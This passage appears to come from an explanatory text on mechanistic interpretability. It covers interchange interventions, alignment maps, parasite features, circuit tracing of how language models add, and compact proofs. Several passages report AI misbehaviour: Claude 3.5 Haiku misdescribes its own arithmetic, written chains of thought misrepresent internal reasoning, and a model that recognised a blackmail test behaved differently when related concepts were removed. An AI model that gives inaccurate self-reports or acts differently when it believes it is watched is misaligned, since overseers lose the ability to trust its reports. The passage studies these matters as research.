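One pair of inputs is weak evidence, however. A different network might add b and c first, keep the result at the same location, and then add a. The swap would give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. With a source of (4, 5, 9), the first network would still give 12, but this one would give 1 + (5 + 9), which is 15.

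| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| The full sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that later units use | 6 | 6 |

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. There are 1,000 possible inputs here, so there are a million pairs of base and source. A location that holds a + b scores 100 per cent. One that holds b + c scores 6.7 per cent, because the network's output matches the algorithm's only when a − c is the same in both inputs.

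Comparing ordinary outputs could not have distinguished these two networks, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are equal for every input. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an audit of 50 networks that read images of digits. The intended algorithm uses the shape of a digit and ignores its colour. It was impossible to determine from the networks' answers which algorithm they used, and in one comparison the intended algorithm predicted wrongly for 52 per cent of small interventions.

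Finding the right information inside the network is also not enough. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate model that reads some quantity from the activations, but it might read a + b perfectly from units that have no effect on the output. Geiger and Lu's group designed the swap to rule this out, since it changes the answer only if later parts of the network depend on what was swapped.

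### When units share the variables

The same group then applied the test to a harder problem, in which a network has to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread." On the hardest set of questions, a network built on the language model BERT scored 88 per cent and an older type of network scored 46 per cent. The group hypothesised that a successful network compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results, as a system of formal logic does. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed this structure, while the older one showed no sign of it. So the test can give a negative result, at least when researchers look for variables in whole groups of units.

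Trained networks often mix several variables in the same units, though. Suppose the adding network computes S but stores it mixed with c in two units, u = 2S + c and v = S + 2c, and outputs (u + v)/3, which equals S + c. For the base (1, 2, 3), u and v are both 9. For the source (4, 5, 6), u is 24 and v is 21. Overwriting u alone gives an output of 11, and overwriting v alone gives 10. Neither is 12, the output expected with S from the source and c from the base, so a researcher who swapped one unit at a time would reject a correct hypothesis.

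The researcher can fix this by converting the base activations into S and c before changing S. Since S = (2u − v)/3 and c = (2v − u)/3, the base activations give S = 3 and c = 3. Replacing S with 9 and converting back gives u = 21 and v = 15, and the network outputs 12.

With a real network, nobody knows the right conversion in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger and others developed, uses gradient descent to adjust the conversion until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. The conversion is usually a rotation, which turns the space of activations without stretching it. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), this method made interchange interventions practical for large language models.

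*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that needed such a map. The network received two pairs of objects and had to classify the pairs as alike if both contained matching objects or both contained mismatched ones. Psychologists who study this task in children and chimpanzees suspect that their subjects use an algorithm with three comparisons, one within each pair and one between the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of units for these comparisons in the network, but they found the corresponding variables after a rotation.

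### A map that does the work itself

Distributed alignment search trains the map to fit the hypothesis being tested, so a good match may come from the map rather than the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some map will match the two. Their other assumptions are fairly weak. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, and the network must have room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.

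The adding network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose it actually adds b and c first, and a researcher wants to show that it adds a and b first. Its activations differ for each of the thousand inputs, so a complicated enough map can assign the correct value of a + b to every activation pattern. If a swap sets a + b to 9 and c to 3, the map only has to match this combination to some pattern from which the network outputs 12. Such a pattern must exist because the network can output 12, but the map does most of the addition itself by selecting it.

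Sutter and Minder's group also tested this in practice on the open-weight Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent in models whose weights were still random, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, could not do the task even after full training, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them.

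The model with 410 million weights could name the right person only after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training, including before that point, so its accuracy did not show whether the model had learned the task. In a smaller experiment, on the task with two pairs of objects, a map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network.

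Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow only linear maps, which combine activations by weighting and adding them, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, they can no longer rule out any hypothesis. It is unclear how often networks store variables non-linearly. Small networks that repeat sequences of symbols store each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. But in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

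The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Some of the maps in these experiments worked on sentences they had not been trained on, so they had not simply memorised the answers. But the map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

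The dilemma concerns maps that are too powerful, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports problems even without such maps. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a function known as XOR. The network was small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

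They searched in two ways. The first search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could represent each variable. It found 159 alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The second started from the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR with everything else removed. The units in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

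As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search began from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it began from circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The search undercounted the explanations because it left out large circuits and some kinds of reading. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats it as a general fact that more than one alignment map may connect the same network and algorithm.

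How alarming this is depends on how the explanations differ. Méloux's group calls two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many of the 45,543 may therefore describe the same steps but place them in different parts of the network. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass because, apart from some random noise, it has only four inputs and so sixteen pairs of base and source, which cannot rule out many explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, as expected if a richer task excludes more of them.

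The problem still occurred in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because several circuits were about equally simple, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

### Does a linear map solve the problem?

The most common reply is to restrict the map. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), for example, uses only linear maps, partly because unrestricted maps can match anything. The experiment with Juana and Kristi provides some evidence for this restriction, since linear maps did badly on untrained models and improved roughly in step with the models' own ability. However, the maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so part of the score may have come from the maps rather than the model.

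A linear map can also pass the test perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose one unit in an adding network computes a + b + c directly, and the network outputs that sum. A second unit computes a + b, but no later unit uses its value. A researcher can define S as the second unit's value and c as the full sum minus S, both of which are linear. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the full sum is 6, so c is 3. The researcher replaces S with 9, its value for the source input (4, 5, 6), and converts back. This sets the second unit to 9 and the full sum to 9 + 3 = 12, so the network outputs 12.

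The same thing happens for all million pairs, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. But the network never uses a + b to get its answer, and deleting the unit that records a + b would change no output. The map creates the connection, because replacing S under this map changes the full sum as well as the record.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with much the same structure. They are inclined to accept that it implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets an experimenter fully control the output in the algorithm's terms. But they understand why someone would deny that the circuit really works this way, and they think that saying it implements the algorithm may explain very little.

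A similar problem can arise in real language models. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a map can join a direction in a model's activations that separates inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Swapping the property then appears to cause the change, and they call the result a *parasite feature*. To show that this can happen, they invented a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. In the model Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the rule appear to hold. Moving the supposed feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushed the model from "is" towards "are".

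That rule is implausible, but researchers had seriously proposed the one in the second example. Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If so, copying the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this result, but the slightly more flexible map could.

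Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions that the map had used. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random directions instead left it at about 99.1 per cent. The model seemed to make little use of its supposed carry. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Their plots of the activations provide a second check. For the ordinary rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, each sentence already lay in the region that produces the right verb. In the two suspicious cases, all the sentences lay in one neutral region, and only the intervention moved them out of it. Checks like these make a high score much more convincing. The group also proved that a rotation can pick out a parasite feature under stricter conditions, so rotations need these checks too.

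### Trying the explanation on new inputs

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before anyone aligned algorithms with neural networks. They argued that if carrying out a computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object carries out almost every computation. Defenders of the idea of physical computation hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the object to have the right causes and effects. In their article on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem about unrestricted maps revives the objection in a stronger form, because those maps do respect causes and effects.

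One answer is that it depends on what the explanation is for. To explain one completely specified behaviour of one network at one moment, we could hardly ask for more than a successful abstraction. But people nearly always want to know what the network will do with untried inputs or after further training. An algorithm can help with this only if the network applies it to new inputs on its own. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. If she fails, the earlier tests did not show that she was comparing pairs.

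This requirement excludes, for example, the map that failed on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues also cite some positive evidence, from experiments in which a model had to determine whether a price lay between two others. The price could be given in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Linear maps that located the causal variables helped predict the model's performance on such variants, including some where other prediction methods could fail.

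Testing a description on new inputs is probably the best single reply to the dilemma, but it doesn't catch every fault. The adding network with the unused record would also pass tests on new inputs, as long as both units kept giving correct values. The fault shows up only when someone deletes the record, or trains the network further and the two units' values diverge. Researchers who care about the mechanism therefore need to vary the kind of intervention as well as the inputs.

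An average score of 90 per cent on the swap test could mean that the algorithm is roughly right for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs according to how well they behave in swaps with each other, which shows where an explanation works and where it fails. This seems a better use of the test than comparing averages. In a toy logic task, they recovered a complete algorithm by repeating the procedure on what the previous attempt had left unexplained.

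Even a perfect score applies only to the pairs that researchers tested, a point *PLOT* (2026) makes about exact abstraction in general. If the pairs were chosen at random, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the rate of disagreement, but it doesn't prove the rate is zero.

### Living with several descriptions

Méloux and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that nobody needs a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Engineers who want only to predict or control a network could likewise use whichever explanation lets them do this well, without asking whether it is the true one.

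Several descriptions of one system can be true at different levels. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues represent bubble sort, a method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, as a causal model. They then simplify it into a model in which any sorted list counts as a solution. The original model describes the steps, while the simplified one describes something close to the contract.

Rival descriptions at the same level, however, can conflict. The two small XOR networks described earlier gave the same answers until a sensor failed. Two explanations of a single network could differ in the same way, and then at most one of them would correctly predict what happens when the sensor breaks. Giving the network the faulty reading would show which, if either, is right, though people who never expect a broken sensor may keep both. When explanations differ only over where in the network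 a variable is represented, the disagreement matters mainly to someone who intends to edit the network, and editing it is also the way to test them.

When many explanations survive testing, the tests were often too easy. The network may also have no sharp boundary between its algorithm and its arithmetic, and each neat description may fit a little imperfectly. We cannot infer from enumerations on two-input networks how common each case is in large models.

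### Whose abstraction counts?

Software also has rival descriptions, though programmers barely notice them. In the earlier example, the list [3, 1, 3] stood for a set, but someone could equally read it as the number 313. Putting a 5 at the front then turns 313 into 5313, as an operation called "write a 5 in front" should. The code satisfies Hoare's condition under both the map to sets and the map to numbers.

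The programmer determines which map is right by saying that the list represents a set, and this also determines what counts as a mistake. Deleting only the first 3 was therefore a bug, but it would be correct if the list represented a number that should lose its first 3. The machine does the same thing in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't determine which map is right. A person who had the machine code but no documentation could face the same kind of choice as a researcher with a network.

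For most networks, nobody has specified in advance which algorithm the network should follow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that follows a simple algorithm on every input except one. We could say that it uses the simple algorithm and makes a mistake, or that it correctly follows a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. The formal test favours the second description because it matches exactly, but on that view the network can never make a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest preferring the simpler algorithm where it predicts better, or asking whether the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and corrects it. Both suggestions are reasonable, though neither has the authority of a specification written before the code.

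Developers can supply the missing intention themselves by choosing an algorithm and then training the network to follow it, but only if they can write the algorithm down. For 20 of the 50 digit networks, the researchers randomly chose how each network should respond to a digit's shape and colour and trained it to do so, so they knew the true algorithm before the audit began. This gives researchers something to check their methods against, much as Jonas and Kording had with the processor.

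An intention also settles only what a system is supposed to compute, which may differ from what it does compute. A program's author has stated how the simpler description maps onto the code, so anyone can check the code against that map. Researchers studying a network have to find the map themselves, even if developers trained the network towards a chosen algorithm, and then show that the network performs the computation and not the map.

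## What separates explained behaviour from behaviour that is only predicted?

Someone who has watched a language model do a few thousand sums can predict that it will probably get the next one right without having explained how it adds. Similarly, a harbour master can predict high water to within minutes from a tide table based on years of past measurements, without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. If engineers then build a barrage across the bay, the times in the table will be wrong, and nobody could have predicted that from the table.

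An explanation should do more than the tide table, and there are four natural ways to check whether it does.

1. *New cases.* People can use it to predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.
2. *Interventions.* Its predictions still hold when someone changes a value inside the network.
3. *Brevity.* It is much shorter than the network itself.
4. *Failure.* People can use it to work out when the behaviour will go wrong.

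An account can meet some of these criteria and not others. A complete list of a network's weights meets the first two perfectly, since anyone can use it to calculate the output for a new input or after changing an activation. But the list is no shorter than the network, and people can find mistakes with it only by running one input after another. The sentence "this model adds two numbers" is very short and predicts most of the answers, but it can't be used to predict what an intervention will do or where the next mistake will occur.

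New mechanist philosophers hold that people explain why something happens by showing how it happens. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this idea to neural networks. Researchers divide the network into parts, find out what each part does, and sometimes reassemble the parts in a model of their own. In one of his examples, researchers at OpenAI traced how an image-recognition network detects curves by combining short lines, then set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. Arithmetic is well suited to this work because people agree on the right answers and know at least one way to reach them.

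### Addition on a clock

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network concerns a very small one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

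The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds by rotating the hand. It has five main clocks, which run at different speeds. On one of them, each increase of 1 moves the hand by 14/113 of a full turn. On that clock, the calculation for 100 + 20 goes as follows:

- For 100, the hand makes 12 full turns and another 44/113, which puts it at 140.2 degrees. The cosine of this angle is −0.77 and the sine is 0.64.
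- For 20, it makes 2 full turns and another 54/113, which puts it at 172.0 degrees. The cosine is −0.99 and the sine is 0.14.
- The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines: (−0.77) × (−0.99) − 0.64 × 0.14 = 0.67.
- The sine of the combined angle is 0.64 × (−0.99) + (−0.77) × 0.14 = −0.74.
- Each possible answer c gets the score 0.67 × cos(c's angle) − 0.74 × sin(c's angle). The hand for 7 is at exactly the combined angle, so 7 scores 0.67² + 0.74², or about 1, which is the maximum.

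One clock is not enough to separate 7 from 15, because their hands are only 1/113 of a turn apart, so 15 scores 0.998 and 7 scores 1. On another of the five clocks, the two hands point in almost opposite directions. If all five clocks count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those frequencies made it slightly better. The account also needs only five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry, whereas the network has about 226,000 weights, judging by the sizes they give.

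The account does less well on failure. During training, the network first memorised its examples and got most other sums wrong, until its accuracy on them rose sharply after about 10,000 rounds. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage, and they found that the method had formed well before the jump. But they could not predict when the jump would come. The account also doesn't necessarily apply to other networks, since researchers later found that some small transformers do the same task by a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm.

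### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 77 to 98 per cent right.

In all three models, the activations for a number roughly follow a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. It combines a position on a straight line with the positions of the hands on four clocks, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The line needs one number and each clock needs two, so nine numbers describe the whole position. To add 36 and 59, the model can turn each clock's hand separately, without carrying anything from one clock to another. The hand of the 10-step clock moves 6 tenths of a turn and then 9 tenths, which leaves it at 5 tenths, so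 the answer ends in 5. The hand of the 100-step clock moves 36 hundredths of a turn and then 59 hundredths, which leaves it at 95 hundredths.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix most thoroughly on GPT-J, the oldest of the three models. They gave it a sum in which one number was wrong, then replaced the activations for that number with those the helix formula predicts for the right number. At the most effective layer, this pushed the model towards the right answer 86 per cent as strongly as inserting the real activations did. For a polynomial with nine terms, the figure was 37 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which suggests that the formula can't fit arbitrary data, unlike the unrestricted maps that could align an algorithm with an untrained network.

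Kantamneni and Tegmark also found roughly where each step happens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together at the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that produces the new helix from the old ones. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric rules as the small network, where the corresponding step has not been isolated either. The helix also does not fully describe how the models represent numbers, since a general-purpose summary of the activations worked better for whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5. The evidence for the clock method in addition was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

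GPT-J's mistakes are the most revealing evidence. It gets 19.5 per cent of the sums wrong. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 46 per cent are exactly 10 too low and 28 per cent are exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign that answers 10 too low are especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they should be if the model were making the familiar mistake of forgetting to carry.

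The helix provides a better explanation. Because 10 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, the numbers 85, 95 and 105 have the same position on three of the four clocks, and only the 100-step clock and the line distinguish them. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall every 10 steps. They also tend to slope downwards as the numbers get larger, which fits with answers that are too low being more common. The helix accounts for the kind of mistake GPT-J makes, but not for which sums it gets wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out this explanation after seeing the mistakes, so it would be more convincing if it predicted the errors of a model that nobody had tested yet.

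### How to trace a circuit

Kantamneni and Tegmark had a good idea of what to look for, because researchers had already explained the small network. For most behaviour, nobody has a hypothesis to start from. Researchers at Anthropic developed *circuit tracing* for this situation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. *Train a replacement.* A second network learns to reproduce the output of the model's ordinary units (those outside the attention heads) from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the units do to the activations, and it doesn't only describe the activations at one point. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest version had 30 million features.
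2. *Correct it for one prompt.* The researchers run both networks on the same prompt and add whatever the replacement gets wrong as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, from the original model. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt.
3. *Calculate the links.* For each pair of active features, they multiply the activation of the earlier one by the strength of its connection to the later one. If the activation is 2 and the connection is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1. The result is a network of contributions called an attribution graph.
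4. *Prune the graph.* They keep the features and links that matter most to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, but it still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.
5. *Label and group.* People read examples of text that activates each feature, decide what it represents, and combine features that play a similar part.
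6. *Intervene.* They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the model. Without the corrections in step 2, the best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard because the researchers had excluded those where the model predicted the next token with very high confidence.

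*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

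When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98. This fits the graph, because the rough size stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against putting too much weight on such neat results.

The account did better on new cases. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. That year is the volume number added to the year before the journal began, which ends in 9. A volume number ending in 6 therefore gives a year ending in 5, in this case 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. Someone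 who had tested the model only on sums would have had no reason to expect the same feature to help it date a journal.

The two accounts of addition are roughly compatible. A table of last digits does the same job as the 10-step clock, and the path for rough size could use the line or the 100-step clock. But the two accounts concern different models, and other researchers describe addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules rather than a single algorithm.

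Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This isn't the share of the model's behaviour they explained, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. The examples they published are all successes, and they say that even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

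### Asking the model

People can't rely on asking a model how it does things, because its description can differ from the computation it used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths as before, with no sign of the carrying the model had described.

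Claude's description predicts its answers extremely well, since the school method gives the right result for every sum. It is also short and easy to understand. Anyone could tell that it was false only by looking inside the model, where one step produces "near 92"; the school method has no such step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add without reference to any description.

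A self-report is therefore another output that needs explaining, but it isn't always wrong. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision, and added that her condition looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would point to gallbladder trouble, so its stated reason matched at least part of the real one. The two reports sound equally plausible, and people cannot tell from the text which to believe.

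Newer models can report on themselves to some extent. In 2026 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, a Claude model could, about half the time, name a word that the researchers had inserted into its activations. This is far more often than chance would predict, but naming a word is much simpler than describing a calculation. Success depended heavily on the model's shared format for words, so models may be better at reporting things that pass through this format, such as a diagnosis, than steps that stay outside it.

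A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Claude made its remark about carrying after it had answered, so the remark could not have helped to produce the answer. A chain of thought may help, because the model can use that text when it produces the later tokens. People can test this by editing the text. Suppose a model writes "6 + 9 = 15" on its way to 95, and someone changes the 15 to 16. If the model now answers 96, it was using that line. If it still answers 95, it probably got the answer in some other way.

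Even when a chain of thought passes this test, it explains only how the model got from one line to the next. A forward pass produces each token, and the text doesn't show what happened inside that pass. The text can still be informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the blackmail test that it was being tested, the remark reflected something that affected its behaviour, since removing the related concepts also led to some blackmail attempts. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside a model, and they doubt that doctors should rely on it.

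The following table compares the accounts of addition by the four criteria.

| Account | New sums | Interventions | Short? | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Always right | Always right | No | Found only by running each sum |
| "It adds" | Right when the model is | No predictions | Yes | No predictions |
| Five clocks (small network) | Nearly always right | Held up well | Yes | Few to explain after training |
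| Helix (GPT-J) | Right when the model is | Mostly held up | Yes, but one step is missing | The kind of mistake, not the sums |
| Parallel paths (Claude) | Extended to dates of journals | Mostly held up | Yes, after much pruning | Not tested |
| Claude's own description | Right when the model is | Does not fit the traced steps | Yes | No sign that it would help |

Predicting new cases is the weakest test, because "it adds" and Claude's false description predict ordinary sums as well as the helix does. Interventions best separate the real explanations from the rest, although the weights pass that test too. The weights lack brevity, but brevity is hard to measure because researchers can shorten almost any account by leaving out the awkward parts.

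### What a good explanation can buy

One way to measure an explanation's brevity fairly is to penalise omissions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this by turning an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. If the explanation is good, the proof should be short and the guaranteed share should be close to the true one.

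Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and all worked in much the same way. An attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4 times for every increase of 1, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 12, 7, 40 and 23, almost all the weight falls on 40. If it is 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets only 3.4 times the weight of each 39, or about 53 per cent of the total. People can therefore use the explanation to look for mistakes among inputs whose other numbers are just below the largest.

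The simplest proof is to run the model on every input and count the right answers, which requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head computes a weighted average, so two different wrong numbers together can do no more harm than the worse of them would do alone. This proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, and there are fewer than 100,000 such combinations. The shortest proofs also use how the weights grow. They replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume that the approximation errors do as much damage as possible.

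| Proof | Knowledge of the inside | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| One wrong number at a time | How the model's paths combine | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| One of the shortest proofs | The full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker. The model is as accurate as before, and the 30 points missing from the guarantee are due to details that the explanation leaves out or gets slightly wrong. Without one of the approximations, a proof of about the same length guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9 per cent.

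It takes insight to write a proof that is both short and gives a tight bound, but either can be achieved without understanding. An empty proof is as short as possible and guarantees only an accuracy of at least zero, while trying every input gives a perfect bound. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length and found that the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, though even in the clearest case this accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because researchers can use it to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whatever other method they used to find the explanation.

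The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred small effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 1. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 100. With many layers, this allowance can soon become so large that the guarantee is worthless, even though the real errors are harmless. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with one layer and one attention head, and they suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

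One suggestion is to assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. The method would then probably work on larger networks, but its result would no longer be a guarantee and would have something in common with statistical testing. As with any formal verification, researchers must also be able to state exactly what counts as a right answer.

### Does every behaviour have a short explanation?

Researchers may have failed to explain most of what language models do because their tools are poor, or because no short explanation exists. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram thinks it is mostly because no short explanation exists. He has long argued that many simple systems are *computationally irreducible*, which means there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. He believes that training picks out whichever complicated computation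 happens to give the right results, and that we should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of how a trained system works.

His evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, each cell in a grid follows one of two rules that determine its colour from the cells above it. The goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A program changes one randomly chosen cell's rule at a time and keeps the change unless it makes things worse. The program reliably succeeds, but different runs produce different solutions, and most of them look as if they just happen to work. A person can easily build a simple solution by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the program doesn't normally find it.

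This shows that a search can miss a simple solution and find a messy one, and there is no obvious reason why training a network could not do the same. But Wolfram judges mostly by eye that his solutions have no mechanism, and the network that adds modulo 113 would probably have seemed to lack one too. Its weights look like a jumble until someone converts them into frequencies, five of which stand out. Wolfram's program also did nothing to favour simple solutions, since it kept any change that didn't make the result worse. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with a penalty on large weights, and they think the penalty drove the change from memorising to the trigonometric method. Without this penalty or something similar, their networks never made the change.

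Wolfram himself expects "pockets" of reducibility, where a shorter description exists. So the dispute is largely about how big these pockets are, and his grids can't show that for language models.

A second argument is about efficiency. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges predicts that as systems improve, explaining them will become harder and sometimes impossible. A perfectly optimised system would waste nothing, so any correct explanation would have to be as large as the system. Gyges does not try to prove this prediction.

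Today's networks are far from that limit. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1 per cent of GPT-J's units and fixed the rest at their average values, the model could still do 80 per cent of the sums it was tested on. The argument also concerns a complete explanation of the system. Someone who asks how a model adds doesn't need to know how it rhymes, and can accept an answer that leaves out small effects. A system with no shorter description as a whole might still have parts that are easy to describe.

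Still, Wolfram and Gyges are right that some behaviour has no short description. Suppose a network has memorised a list of random telephone numbers. We can write the list as a string of n zeros and ones, and there are 2ⁿ such strings. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so fewer than 1 string in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than the string itself. For nearly all lists, then, no formula much shorter than the list gives the right number for each name.

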